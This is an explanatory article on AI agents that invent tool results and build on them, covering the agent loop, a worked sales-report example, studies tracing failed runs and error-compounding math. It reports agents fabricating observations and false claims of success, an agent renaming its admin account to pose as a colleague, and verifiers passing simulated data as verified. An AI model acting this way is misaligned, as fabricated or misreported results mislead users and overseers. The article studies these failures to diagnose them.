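# How an AI agent's own fabricated results affect its later steps

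## How an invented result becomes an input to later steps

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database query, and the program carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. Sometimes the model produces a result that no tool returned, such as an account balance nobody looked up or a passing test that never ran. A reader can discard a false statement in a single reply, but an agent's invented result stays in the text from which the model produces every later step, so a calculation, file or email may be based on it.

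### The agent loop

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model's input, called its context, therefore includes the text it has just written. Nothing in this procedure checks whether that text is true. After a line that announces a query result, the model is likely to write a plausible result, whether or not anyone has run the query.

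A model on its own can only produce text. The harness is the program around it that runs its tool calls and assembles the text it reads next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. The harness runs any requested tool, appends the output to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. An observation is the text presented in the context as the result of an action. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run.

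Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop as a one-line update:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

$C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the model wrote, $o_t$ is the observation that followed, and $\oplus$ means "append to the end". According to Gumaan, almost every agent framework implements this literally, with the harness copying in the action word for word and then whatever the tool printed. In a fifty-step run, the observation from step 3 is therefore part of the input to all forty-seven later steps, unless the harness trims the text.

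The files and databases do not appear in the equation and affect the next action only through $o_t$. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) call the agent's history the "record" and the actual state of files and databases the "world", and point out that nothing forces the two to match.

For most agents, the context is also the only memory of what happened. Codex sends the model the whole history with each request, and the model keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for Claude, although a beta feature lets the company's servers store the conversation so the developer doesn't have to resend it. Some agents also keep notes in files, but a note influences the model only after the harness copies it back into the context. When the context grows too long, many harnesses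 compact it by replacing the history with a shorter version, which the agent works from afterward.

### Why an invented result looks like a real one

The model may write the observation itself where the tool's output belongs. It may state in prose a result it never obtained. Or it may save the invented result to a plan or notes file and later read it back as fact.

A model can most easily write a tool's reply itself in ReAct, a widely used format that puts the model's reasoning, its actions and the tools' replies in one stream of labelled plain text. The harness has to interrupt the model as soon as it writes the label "Observation", run the tool, and paste in the real output. If the interruption fails, the model carries on and writes the reply too. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports this problem with Llama 3 models,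 which did not stop at the label, although Mixtral did. The developers had to change the label to "Response". *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report of the same fault in a different project.

An invented observation has the same label and position as a real one, and usually the same format. At the next step, the model receives only the text, without a separate record of where each line came from. The text's origin matters little to how the model continues. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, developers may write the earlier assistant messages in a conversation themselves, and Claude continues from them.

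Newer interfaces keep some evidence of where a result came from. In Codex, a tool call and its output are separate items that share an identifier, so a person or program inspecting the run afterwards can look for a claimed result with no output behind it. This helps the agent much less, because when the model copies a sales total into a calculation, a notes file or a summary, it leaves out the identifier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional integrity check on stored data confirms that an item is intact but doesn't show that it is correct. For the same paper, Claude annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in 25 of them the failure began with a fabrication, such as a lookup result or a verification that no agent had performed.

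How often models invent results depends a good deal on the harness. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran thirteen models in a ReAct loop that had no stop sequence and gave priority to any line marked as a final answer. The proprietary models produced 469 runs with no tool calls. In 462 of those, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same response, so the harness accepted the answer and never ran the action. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its native function-calling interface. Gurram's runs ended once the harness accepted a final answer, so no later step could build on an invented one. In a harness that lets the conversation continue, the invented answer would become part of the history.

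How honestly a model answers also depends on whether the context shows that something went wrong. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and then gave it an unusable reply. In one of their illustrations, the tool returns a corrupted account balance and a model might report an invented "$4,182.30". When the tool's reply carried an error status, the model gave no dishonest answers under their standard prompt. When the reply had the status "ok" but the value was redacted, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. They counted invented values, unusable text passed on as the answer, and false excuses for not answering as dishonest.

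Training can make an agent more or less likely to invent tool results. Developers often train agents on recorded trajectories, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model which learns to predict the tool outputs in those recordings learns to generate such outputs instead of calling the tool. Developers can avoid this by excluding tool outputs from the training objective, so that the model learns only from its own reasoning, calls and answers. Newer models invent less. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 500 prompts that called for tools the model did not have. Claude Opus 4.6 invented nothing on 26.0% of them, and Mythos Preview invented nothing on 84.8%.

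### A sales report built on an invented figure

This example and its numbers are made up. A user asks an agent to write a quarterly sales report and email it to the sales director. The report should give growth over the previous quarter and set the next marketing budget at 10% of sales. If the agent queried the sales database, it would get a total of 39,900.

| Step | What the agent does | What enters the context | What the step takes from the invented figure |
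|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens last quarter's report | A real observation: total sales 42,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | Writes a query for this quarter's total and, in the same output, a result; the harness never runs the query | A fabricated observation: total sales 48,210 | The invention happens here |
| 3 | Computes growth | (48,210 − 42,000) ÷ 42,000 = 14.8% | The total |
| 4 | Sets the budget at 10% of sales and saves it to the budget file | A budget of 4,821, and a real confirmation that the file was saved | The total |
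| 5 | Drafts the report | Text that gives sales, growth and budget | The total, plus the two numbers derived from it |
| 6 | Emails the report | A real confirmation that the message went out | Everything in the draft |

Sales fell by 5%, but the director now reads that they rose by 14.8%. Yet the agent makes no mistakes after step 2. Its division is right, its budget follows the 10% rule, and its report matches the figures it has. The confirmations at steps 4 and 6 are also genuine. They are receipts, which are observations that report whether an action that changes something succeeded. Someone who skims the run sees several tool calls that worked and one wrong number that looks like the others. By the end, the number is also in a budget file and in somebody's inbox, and deleting step 2 from the context would not change either one.

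### Three kinds of wrong entry

In the run above, 48,210 is a fabricated observation because no tool or environment produced it. The same number could have entered the context at step 2 in other ways. If the query had returned correct totals for four regions and the agent had added them up wrongly, 48,210 would be the agent's own wrong answer, and the rows that contradict it would be a few lines above it. If the query had run but the database had counted some orders twice, 48,210 would be a wrong result from a real tool. Inspecting the log would not reveal this error, since the call and the output would both be genuine, so finding it would require a second source.

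Researchers do not use "fabrication" and related terms consistently. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because a truncated file read had given it only half the rows. They count this as fabrication because the agent asserted a wrong value as fact, even though it had read those rows from a real tool. By their definition, agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when replies were incomplete but plausible, and in 15.3% when the system denied access outright. *AgentRobustBench* goes further and defines a "fabricated observation" as plausible but incorrect data from a tool, although the bug report it cites concerns a model that wrote the tool's reply itself. *Agent-Diff* (2026) distinguishes more finely between an agent that claims an action absent from the log and one that claims success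 despite contrary evidence. For most of this literature, it is safer to rely on what entered the agent's context than on the name a study gives it.

In some borderline cases, the agent invents part of a query but gets a real result. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial agent that was asked about defects at a factory's bonding station. It queried the database with a made-up identifier, BOND-1. The database correctly returned zero rows because the identifier did not exist, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent.

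The main controlled experiments did not plant results that the agent itself had invented:

- Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, filled a model's history with wrong answers to a running-sum task.
- Gumaan recorded failed tool calls together with accurate error messages.
- Gurram changed one argument in the agent's first tool call, for instance London to Manchester, so that the tool gave a correct answer to the wrong question.
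- Pakhomov and colleagues planted false receipts, and in a separate test rewrote one of the agent's actions to show a correct value that it had never set.

Of these, the false receipts are closest to a fabricated observation. In one condition, Pakhomov and colleagues inserted a failure message that no tool had produced. But the researchers wrote that message, whereas an agent's own invention is text to which the model assigned a high probability in that context. The invention may well fit its surroundings better than a planted error and be harder to notice.

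A stronger reason not to generalize from one kind of entry to another is that they differ in what the agent must do to recover. In the running-sum task, the correct values stay in the context throughout, so the model can always work out the right answer. The sales agent doesn't have the correct values in its context and has to go back to the database. Gurram's agents had a real observation in the log, but it was for the wrong city, so they had to notice the error and repeat the call. Of 286 tasks that went from right to wrong after the swap, 157 ended without the agent ever making the call with the correct argument.

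The experiments also measure different harms. Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes make new mistakes more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. They scored each turn by whether the model updated the running sum correctly from its previous value, even if that value was already wrong. By this standard, steps 3 and 4 of the sales report are correct, so a model with no self-conditioning could still compute 14.8% from an invented total and email it to the director.

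## Tracing a fabricated result through a failed run

An invented result usually shows up at the end of a run, as a wrong figure in a report or a failed task. An investigator then has to read back to the step where the agent invented it. The steps in between can look normal, as they did in the sales report.

### Reading the log

Wang and colleagues wrote an annotation protocol for this kind of reading and applied it to their 95 failed runs. Its core, with the sales report as the example, is as follows:

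1. Find the earliest unsupported statement that led to the failure. Take each value in the failing output and look for a tool output that contains it, or for the earlier values from which the agent computed it. The growth figure of 14.8% comes from 42,000 and 48,210. A tool returned 42,000 at step 1. No tool returned 48,210, so the error began at step 2.
2. Mark every later step that reuses the statement, including files, notes and sent messages. A text search for "48,210" finds the growth calculation and the draft but misses the budget of 4,821, so the investigator has to follow the arithmetic too.
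3. Look for anything before the failure that contradicted the statement, and note whether the agent used it, acknowledged it and carried on, or never mentioned it. The sales log contains no rival total. It has only a query with no output behind it, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't contradict the figure.
4. Find where the failure became visible. Wang and colleagues take the step at which the agent issues the failing output as final, or the end of the run if there is no such output. Here that is the email at step 6.

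Wang and colleagues work through a real log from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. The error began when the agent renamed the account instead of searching the directory. Every later turn relied on the false belief that Alex had received the question. Two observations contained evidence against this, but the agent acted on neither. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

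A label for the visible failure is a poor substitute for this reading. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification", but an engineer who knew only that label wouldn't know what the verifier should have checked. Sixteen of the runs began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, and the other 12 with a garbled handoff between agents, a misread observation or a defective brief.

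### Where the errors began in 95 failed runs

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for AI assistants. Two systems produced these runs. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and use a terminal. CaptainAgent has a manager that assembles a group of agents with expert roles. The other seven runs come from MAD, a smaller collection. For each run, an instance of Claude read the whole log and filled in 38 fields about the earliest fault that led to the failure.

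Failures most often began with a wrong decision made with adequate information (40 runs). Fabrication came next with 25 runs (26%), and misread or dropped observations accounted for 10. The rest began with faults in handoffs, tool interfaces, task briefs or, in one run, the environment. "Fabrication" covers any fact or result that an agent asserted without observing it, including placeholders as well as invented tool outputs. For example, one agent passed "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool that then reported success.

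In the Who&When runs, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failing output came a median of 5.5 steps later, though in one run it came 126 steps later. The median was 5 steps for fabrications, compared with 6 for wrong decisions and 8.5 for misread observations. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents usually accept an invented fact and report it within a few turns. The figure for fabrications also depends on the systems tested. Based on Wang and colleagues' percentages, about 23 of the 25 fabrications occurred in CaptainAgent, whose runs had a median length of only nine steps. In a run of several hundred steps, an invented fact could persist for many more steps before it reached a final answer.

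In 68 runs (72%), an observation or message before the failure contradicted the false belief or mistaken action, and in 32 of those it appeared before the error occurred. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 60 (88% of the 68), agents had the evidence in their input but didn't act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

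These shares cover every kind of error, so they may be too high for invented results. Contradicting evidence was present in 90% of the Magentic-One runs but in 64% of the CaptainAgent runs, where nearly all the fabrications occurred, possibly because an agent that invents a lookup has no real lookup in its log to contradict it.

Noticing a problem did not fix it either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and in 17 of these the erring agent or its orchestrator flagged it. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. None fully removed the false state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents ended up in the same loop through different actions.

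Wang and colleagues also judged that in 20 runs, mostly those with fabrications, the most direct safeguard would have been to record the source of each stored fact and reject any claim without one. They judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They based these judgements on the logs and did not rerun the agents with the safeguards in place.

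### How far to trust the labels

The annotator was a language model, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of its records. They say the type of error was the hardest thing to label and that human review might well change some of those labels. The count of 25 fabrications is therefore less reliable than the finding that errors tend to enter early.

The human labels that come with Who&When allow a partial comparison. They mark the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The step Claude named as the origin was the same step in 40 of 88 runs and within one step of it in 52. It was earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and an agent only acted on it at the decisive step. It was later in 11 runs. Some disagreement is expected because the two labels are defined differently, but it does mean that two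 careful readers of the same log may name different steps.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, call such labels "inherently ambiguous". To know that correcting one step would have saved a run, an annotator would need the right replacement action and a rerun from that point, and usually has neither. Several errors may also have caused the failure together. In 34 of Wang and colleagues' runs, a second, independent fault also carried through to the failure. Yeh and colleagues therefore mark every step that was wrong given what came before it, was never corrected, and contributed to the failure. This definition is more practical for tracing an invented result because it doesn't require a single cause. They also report that in the tests that introduced Who&When, even the best reasoning models then available found the labelled step in less than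 15% of cases.

An investigator should also check whether an agent wrote the final answer. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of them. Wang and colleagues found this with a plain text search, so the finding does not depend on Claude's annotations.

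Some of these findings apply only to systems with several agents. A lone agent has no manager to give it a garbled task, and it cannot spread a false belief to another agent, although the belief can persist in its own context. In a team, the agent that sees a contradiction may not be the one that made the error, whereas a single agent often has both the error and the contradiction in its context. That might make the error easier to catch, but the study cannot show whether it does. The study also provides little evidence about lasting damage, because in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

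### How long an early error stays hidden

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied single agents that write code and run commands in a terminal. It covers 1,794 runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 tasks in three harnesses. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude drafted the labels here too, but two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

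They marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the "lock-in" after which the agent never recovered, and the first observable sign of trouble. The median positions were steps 7, 12 and 16, and the median run was 27 steps long. A better agent might still have recovered after lock-in. The agent often had less time to correct the error than these medians suggest. Within individual runs, the median gap between error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of errors had no gap, though 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

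In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output to mean that it had succeeded. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong directory, and it spent steps 7 to 22 writing every page of the site there without getting an error. At step 23 it tried to register the files with the version-control program, which returned a message that this was not a repository. No tool had reported that the agent was in the right directory. The agent assumed this from output that was empty but real, so the error is close to a fabricated observation but not quite one. Printing the name of the current directory at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

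Zhao and colleagues call this kind of error a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or environment on which the agent acts. It was the largest single cause of failure, at 30.7%. A false premise is hard to spot from inside the run because later reasoning can be consistent with it. To test this, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already locked in. It recognized 15% of the locked-in cases that stemmed from a false premise when it had just the task's name, and 32% when it also had the task's core requirements. An investigator should therefore read the log alongside the original request.

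The coding agents also treated evidence similarly to the teams. Error signals appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed runs. This is a correlation, and harder tasks may produce both more failures and signals that are harder to interpret. Still, it suggests that poor communication between agents is unlikely to be the only reason they ignore evidence.

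Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not a cause. Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in. But the researchers were counting claims of results or completion backed by fake evidence. Their list of root causes has no entry for fabrication, so a run in which an agent invented a fact at step 3 and built on it would probably appear under "false premise". In the study of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues counted invented facts at the point where a failure started. Their figure is also 26%, but this is a coincidence. The two results are compatible because an agent may invent a fact early and cause a failure, or invent a success late to cover one up. If the only fabrication an investigator has found is a false claim of success near the end of the log, the original error is probably further back.

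### False entries that outlast the session

An agent that saves notes can carry a false result well beyond the run in which it arose. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write programs to control robots, test them in simulation, and save useful code and written memories for later tasks. In one set of runs, the agents practised without instructions or an outside judge, so each had to build its own test of whether it had succeeded.

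One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote a program in its first session to check whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the program on sixteen attempts. Three of these failed, but in all three the object hadn't moved, so the sample had no examples of an object moved to the wrong place. The program then reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong on 91% of them. The agent also used the program's verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. It then recorded the verdict in its memory as established fact, and all its later sessions started from that note.

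The run scored 4.6% overall. Two other runs with the same setup but without that program scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The faulty check very likely explains part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because two identically configured runs elsewhere in the study differed by 20.9 points.

A search for claims with no tool output behind them would have missed this error, because all 699 verdicts came from a program that actually ran. By the definitions used here, they are wrong results from a real tool, even though the agent wrote the tool. The earliest unsupported statement is the assumption that the check worked, which an investigator starting from a later session would find only as a line in memory. When a trace leads back to a saved note, the investigator has to open the session where the agent wrote the note and continue from there.

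*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes an older case in which Joel Zhang, a developer outside the company, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The model also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out hallucinations and other mistakes.

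At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. The false belief came from the model's training data. No tool had returned it, and nothing in the game supported it.

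The report uses the term "context poisoning" for an especially bad form of this problem, in which many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, are "'poisoned' with misinformation about the game state". This could take a very long time to undo, and the model could become fixated on impossible goals. In one example, it planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would move. The report uses the TEA as an example of fixation in general and does not trace that belief through the summaries. It does attribute some fixations to goal-setting and to the second instance of Gemini, which was meant to catch errors but read the same context as the player and had no independent source. The summaries probably made the problem worse, because each one replaced actions and replies that might have exposed the mistake.

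For a second playthrough, Zhang told the model to act as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several hallucinations. The second run also took half as long, but Zhang was using a newer version of the model and a finished harness, so we can't attribute the time saved to the instruction. The report doesn't include a count of how often context poisoning occurred.

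### How many failures follow this pattern

Sinha and colleagues roughly estimated how often agents fail by building on their own mistakes. They took failed runs that other researchers had already annotated and read the stated reasons for failure, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. Examples included plans made illogical by earlier errors and agents that misjudged their progress based on their own previous output. By their reading, about 20% of failures on GAIA resembled self-conditioning, as did 48% on ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in a text-based world, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

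One of the ALFWorld annotations describes an agent whose memory notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had observed there, which set a precedent for all its later notes. This agent seems to have copied its own earlier mistake. In a WebShop run, the agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It could equally have had no better strategy, and it might have searched just as badly without the earlier failures in its history.

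Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct is subjective on these tasks. A search that finds nothing may be a mistake or a sensible attempt, and a reader who knows that the run failed is more likely to call it a mistake. The percentages also depend on two rounds of interpretation, because annotators explained each failure and Sinha and colleagues then decided which explanations fitted the pattern. The percentages are best read as evidence that the pattern is common in these benchmarks. They do not measure how many of the runs would have succeeded without the earlier errors in the context, so Sinha and colleagues turned to a task where they could edit the history.

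## Calculating how errors accumulate over many steps

To tell whether an agent's earlier errors cause later ones, an investigator needs to know how often a long run would fail if they didn't. Long runs would often fail even then, so a low success rate on long tasks is weak evidence of self-conditioning.

### Independent errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. This is its task accuracy. The horizon length $H_s$ is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

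$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% horizon of about 69 steps, and at 99.9% the horizon is about 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal. Improving from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon to about 138 steps, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, regardless of the step number or earlier errors. It also assumes that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error fails the task. Coding agents often violate the second assumption, because a failing test can reveal a mistake in time for them to fix it.

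### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same reasoning to single tokens in a debate at New York University in March 2023. He concluded that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it, are "doomed". LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a later version of the talk, defines $e$ as the probability that a token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, and LeCun considers the problem unfixable "without a major redesign".

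If $e$ were 1%, a model would get a 1,000-token answer right about 0.004% of the time. Models often write correct answers longer than that, so either $e$ is far smaller or the assumptions are wrong. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions, especially that errors are never repaired. For instance, a proof checker can reject a bad step and let the model try again. Miranda proposes testing whether a mathematical model that includes error recovery fits real systems better, but reports no results.

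Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry little risk. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer had 90 such tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest were safe, it would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had that error rate. The decay is still exponential if the risky tokens remain a fixed share of the text. It would be slower than exponential if the number of risky tokens grew more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize but have not measured. They also expect a model that gets a key token wrong to continue fluently from the mistake, which is the kind of failure seen in the sales report.

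Another reply is that models can correct their mistakes as they write. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The chance of a correct final answer can therefore rise as the text gets longer.

Wang and colleagues use invented rates to illustrate how much recovery could matter. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about 60% avoid it. The chance of a run with no errors, $p^t$, is about 5% in both cases, so it is a poor estimate of success for an agent that can find and undo its mistakes.

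### When an error makes later errors more likely

Now suppose that errors do affect what follows. An agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error and a 7% chance at every step after that. The chance that it has made no error before step $t$ is $0.99^{t-1}$, so its overall chance of an error at step $t$ is

$$0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1} + 0.07 \times (1 - 0.99^{t-1}) = 0.07 - 0.06 \times 0.99^{t-1}$$

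Adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 3.2 errors. An agent whose rate stayed at 1% would average 1.0.

| Over 100 steps | 1% throughout | 1% before the first error, 7% after |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error-free run | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 50% horizon | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| Chance of an error at step 100 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Average number of errors | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Average number in runs with at least one error | 1.6 | 5.0 |

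The first two rows are the same because task accuracy counts only runs with no errors, and the higher error rate applies only after a run's first error. Task accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a model self-conditions, since a model that failed every step after its first mistake would have the same task accuracy as one whose error rate did not change.

The hazard has the same limitation, because it is the chance of a *first* error. It can still help show whether the error rate rises during a run. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, looks at the hazard at different stages of a run for this purpose, because the share of error-free runs falls whether the error rate is constant or rising. If the hazard rises, earlier errors of the same kind cannot be the reason, since the runs being counted have none, but a longer context or harder late steps could be.

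Turn accuracy includes the steps after an error. In the example, it falls from 99% at the first step to 95.2% at the hundredth. A longer context could cause the same drop, so Sinha and colleagues also edited the history.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error adds a fixed amount $c$ to the later error rate. The rate at step $t$ is then about $q(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $q$ is the starting rate. If $q$ is 1% and each error adds two percentage points, the rate reaches about 7% by step 100. The paper presents the formula only as an intuition and does not fit $q$ or $c$ to data.

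### Wrong values carried forward

All these calculations count fresh errors, which can be far fewer than the wrong values in a log. In the sales report, the growth figure of 14.8% was wrong only because the invented total was wrong. If the agent had also divided the increase by the new total instead of the old one, getting 12.9%, it would have made a fresh error.

The difference is large in a task with a running total. If the agent has a constant 1% error rate and its errors never cancel out, 63% of its runs have a wrong total after 100 steps. On average, a run has 37 wrong totals out of 100 but only one fresh error. Someone who graded each total against the truth would see the error rate climb from 1% to 63% and might conclude that the model was deteriorating, even though its arithmetic had not got worse.

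Serval planted an error of this kind in the model's own output. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to number each record in a long list. At around step 100, Serval changed the model's latest answer to a number that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model then added one correctly at each step, so its count was still ten too high about 20 steps later. An investigator measuring self-conditioning should score these later counts as correct, but one repairing the run must treat them all as wrong.

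### Exposure bias and the quadratic bound

Researchers described a version of this problem well before language-model agents existed. In ordinary training, a language model predicts the next word of a text that people wrote, so the preceding words are never its own. In use, it continues from its own words, including kinds of mistakes that may not have appeared in its training text. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias in 2015. They proposed reinforcement learning, in which the model generates sequences itself and receives a reward for the result. Sinha and colleagues regard self-conditioning as a similar problem at the level of whole turns.

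In a 2010 paper on imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, Ross and Bagnell calculated how errors accumulate. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations the driver encountered. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the program's expected total penalty over $T$ steps can exceed the driver's by as much as $\varepsilon T^2$.

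The $T^2$ comes from the steps that remain after the first mistake. One bad turn may take the car to the edge of the road, where the good driver never went, so the program has no example of how to get back. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. When $\varepsilon T$ is small, the first mistake has about an $\varepsilon$ chance of happening at each of the $T$ steps and leaves about $T/2$ steps on average, so the expected number of bad steps is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the expected number of bad steps is 4.9 in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If each mistake affected only its own step, the numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

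This is an upper limit, and a learner that can recover from mistakes may do much better. In a 2011 paper with Gordon, they proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and training on those answers too. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies the same intuition to language-model agents, whose early mistakes change the situations they face when making later decisions.

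The argument also supports LeCun's position better than $(1-e)^n$ does. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter argued that models recover from small grammatical slips because the internet is full of slips followed by correct text. Scientific papers rarely show an error and its correction, so a model has fewer examples of recovery to learn from. An agent trained only on error-free trajectories would similarly have few examples of how to recover after inventing a sales total, though reinforcement learning can expose it to its own mistakes.

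### What ordinary runs can show

The most direct way to look for the effect in real runs is to compare steps that follow an error with steps that don't. Rahman, Kim and colleagues made this comparison in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), using human-verified labels for each step of software and computer-use runs. They judged each step by what the agent knew at the time. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

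Striking differences like these can arise even when errors have no influence on each other. Suppose that nine runs in ten are easy, with a 1% error rate at every step, and the tenth is hard, with a 40% rate. Across all the runs combined, the error rate is 3.5% after a correct step and 33% after an error, only because most errors come from the hard runs. Rahman and colleagues' labels also cover mistakes of every kind, including invalid commands that follow from an earlier fault, so their figures cannot isolate the effect of an invented result.

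Comparing runs of the same task by the same model removes much of this problem. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses three runs of each task by each model and examines departures from the tools that successful runs normally use. Wang and colleagues report that one such departure raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also be a departure. However, an unusual call is not necessarily an error, and it may make another unusual call the sensible next step.

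Differences between tasks also make it harder to infer the error rate from how success falls with task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, measured a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. If so, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, but METR found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. Ord concluded in 2026 that the chance of failing per minute probably declines as a task goes on.

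*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves cannot establish that either. If the hazard is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than others, most successes at long lengths come from the easy tasks, so the curve flattens and the hazard seems to fall. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and for five frontier models in one release of METR's data, they suggest that the hazard does not decline. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and in a later release it also depends on how METR obtained the human times.

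### Retries in a contaminated context

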